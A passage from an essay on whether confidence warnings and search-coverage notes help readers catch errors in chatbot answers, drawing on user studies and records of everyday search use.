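Critics worry that people will ignore warnings, or that they will reject correct answers because of them. People in these experiments did not ignore the warnings, but each session was short and the warnings were new. Rejecting correct answers is a serious risk when most answers are correct. Suppose a model gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers, and a warning appears on a quarter of the right ones and two-thirds of the wrong ones, which is compatible with the accuracy of GPT-4o's confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The warning would appear on 225 right answers and about 67 wrong ones. A reader who rejected every answer with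 a warning would lose more than three right answers for every error avoided. A reader who found that 77% of the warnings were false alarms might soon stop reading them.

The same warning works much better if readers respond by checking. They would check 292 answers instead of 1,000 and find two-thirds of the errors. How easy it is to check an answer therefore matters a lot, and a link to the exact passage may help more than a better-worded warning.

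### Saying what the search covered

When a system misses a document, as in the "sixty days" answer, a note on what it searched might help more than a warning about the model's confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study of chatbot design, showed people several ways to present sources. One was a button marked "Researched" that opened to show the number of sources the chatbot had consulted and an overview of them.

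Interviews can show whether people like such a button, but not whether it helps them discover a missing document. It could even do harm, because if one citation raises trust as much as five do, "12 sources consulted" may reassure readers without helping them notice that a document is missing.

Khanna (2025), in *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, developed a measure of how well the results a person has seen represent all the results for a query. In an experiment, people who were aware of this measure became less dogmatic and less resistant to factual information. This effect is different from noticing that a particular document is missing. The measure also covers only the search engine's results, so a document that the engine never indexed does not count as missing.

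A more useful note for the employee would be "Searched nine of ten files in this folder; could not read one scanned file." It would lead her to the second amendment. Software can easily report files it failed to open, folders it had no permission to search and the date of its index. It cannot report that it ranked the decisive document too low, because if it could detect that error, it would have included the document. Such a note would therefore help with only some retrieval misses.

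The Sheffield interviewee's loss of faith in Google suggests that people reconsider when they learn what a search leaves out. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's remark to an interviewer who had just raised the subject, but it is a reason to run the experiment.

### From the laboratory to daily use

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Ding and colleagues paid theirs two dollars, and someone completing a paid task has less reason to check a chatbot's answer than someone about to cancel a contract. But asking people to rate the accuracy of every answer makes them think about accuracy, which they may rarely do at work. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments make readers look more or less careful than they are.

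Studies that last a single session also can't show what people learn over time. Someone who uses the same assistant for months may find out that it is weak on dates, or may grow careless after many good answers. But people learn only from the errors they find out about, so they may remember a search that missed a document as a success.

Records of daily use, by contrast, show what readers did but not whether they noticed an error. Google users ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to result pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to those without one. They may have left with the right answer, with a wrong one they believed, or in frustration.

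To find out, researchers would have to study people doing real work and separately determine what their searches had missed. Blair and Maron came close, but the lawsuit had just been settled, so less depended on the lawyers' searches than during the case. Their study took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars.
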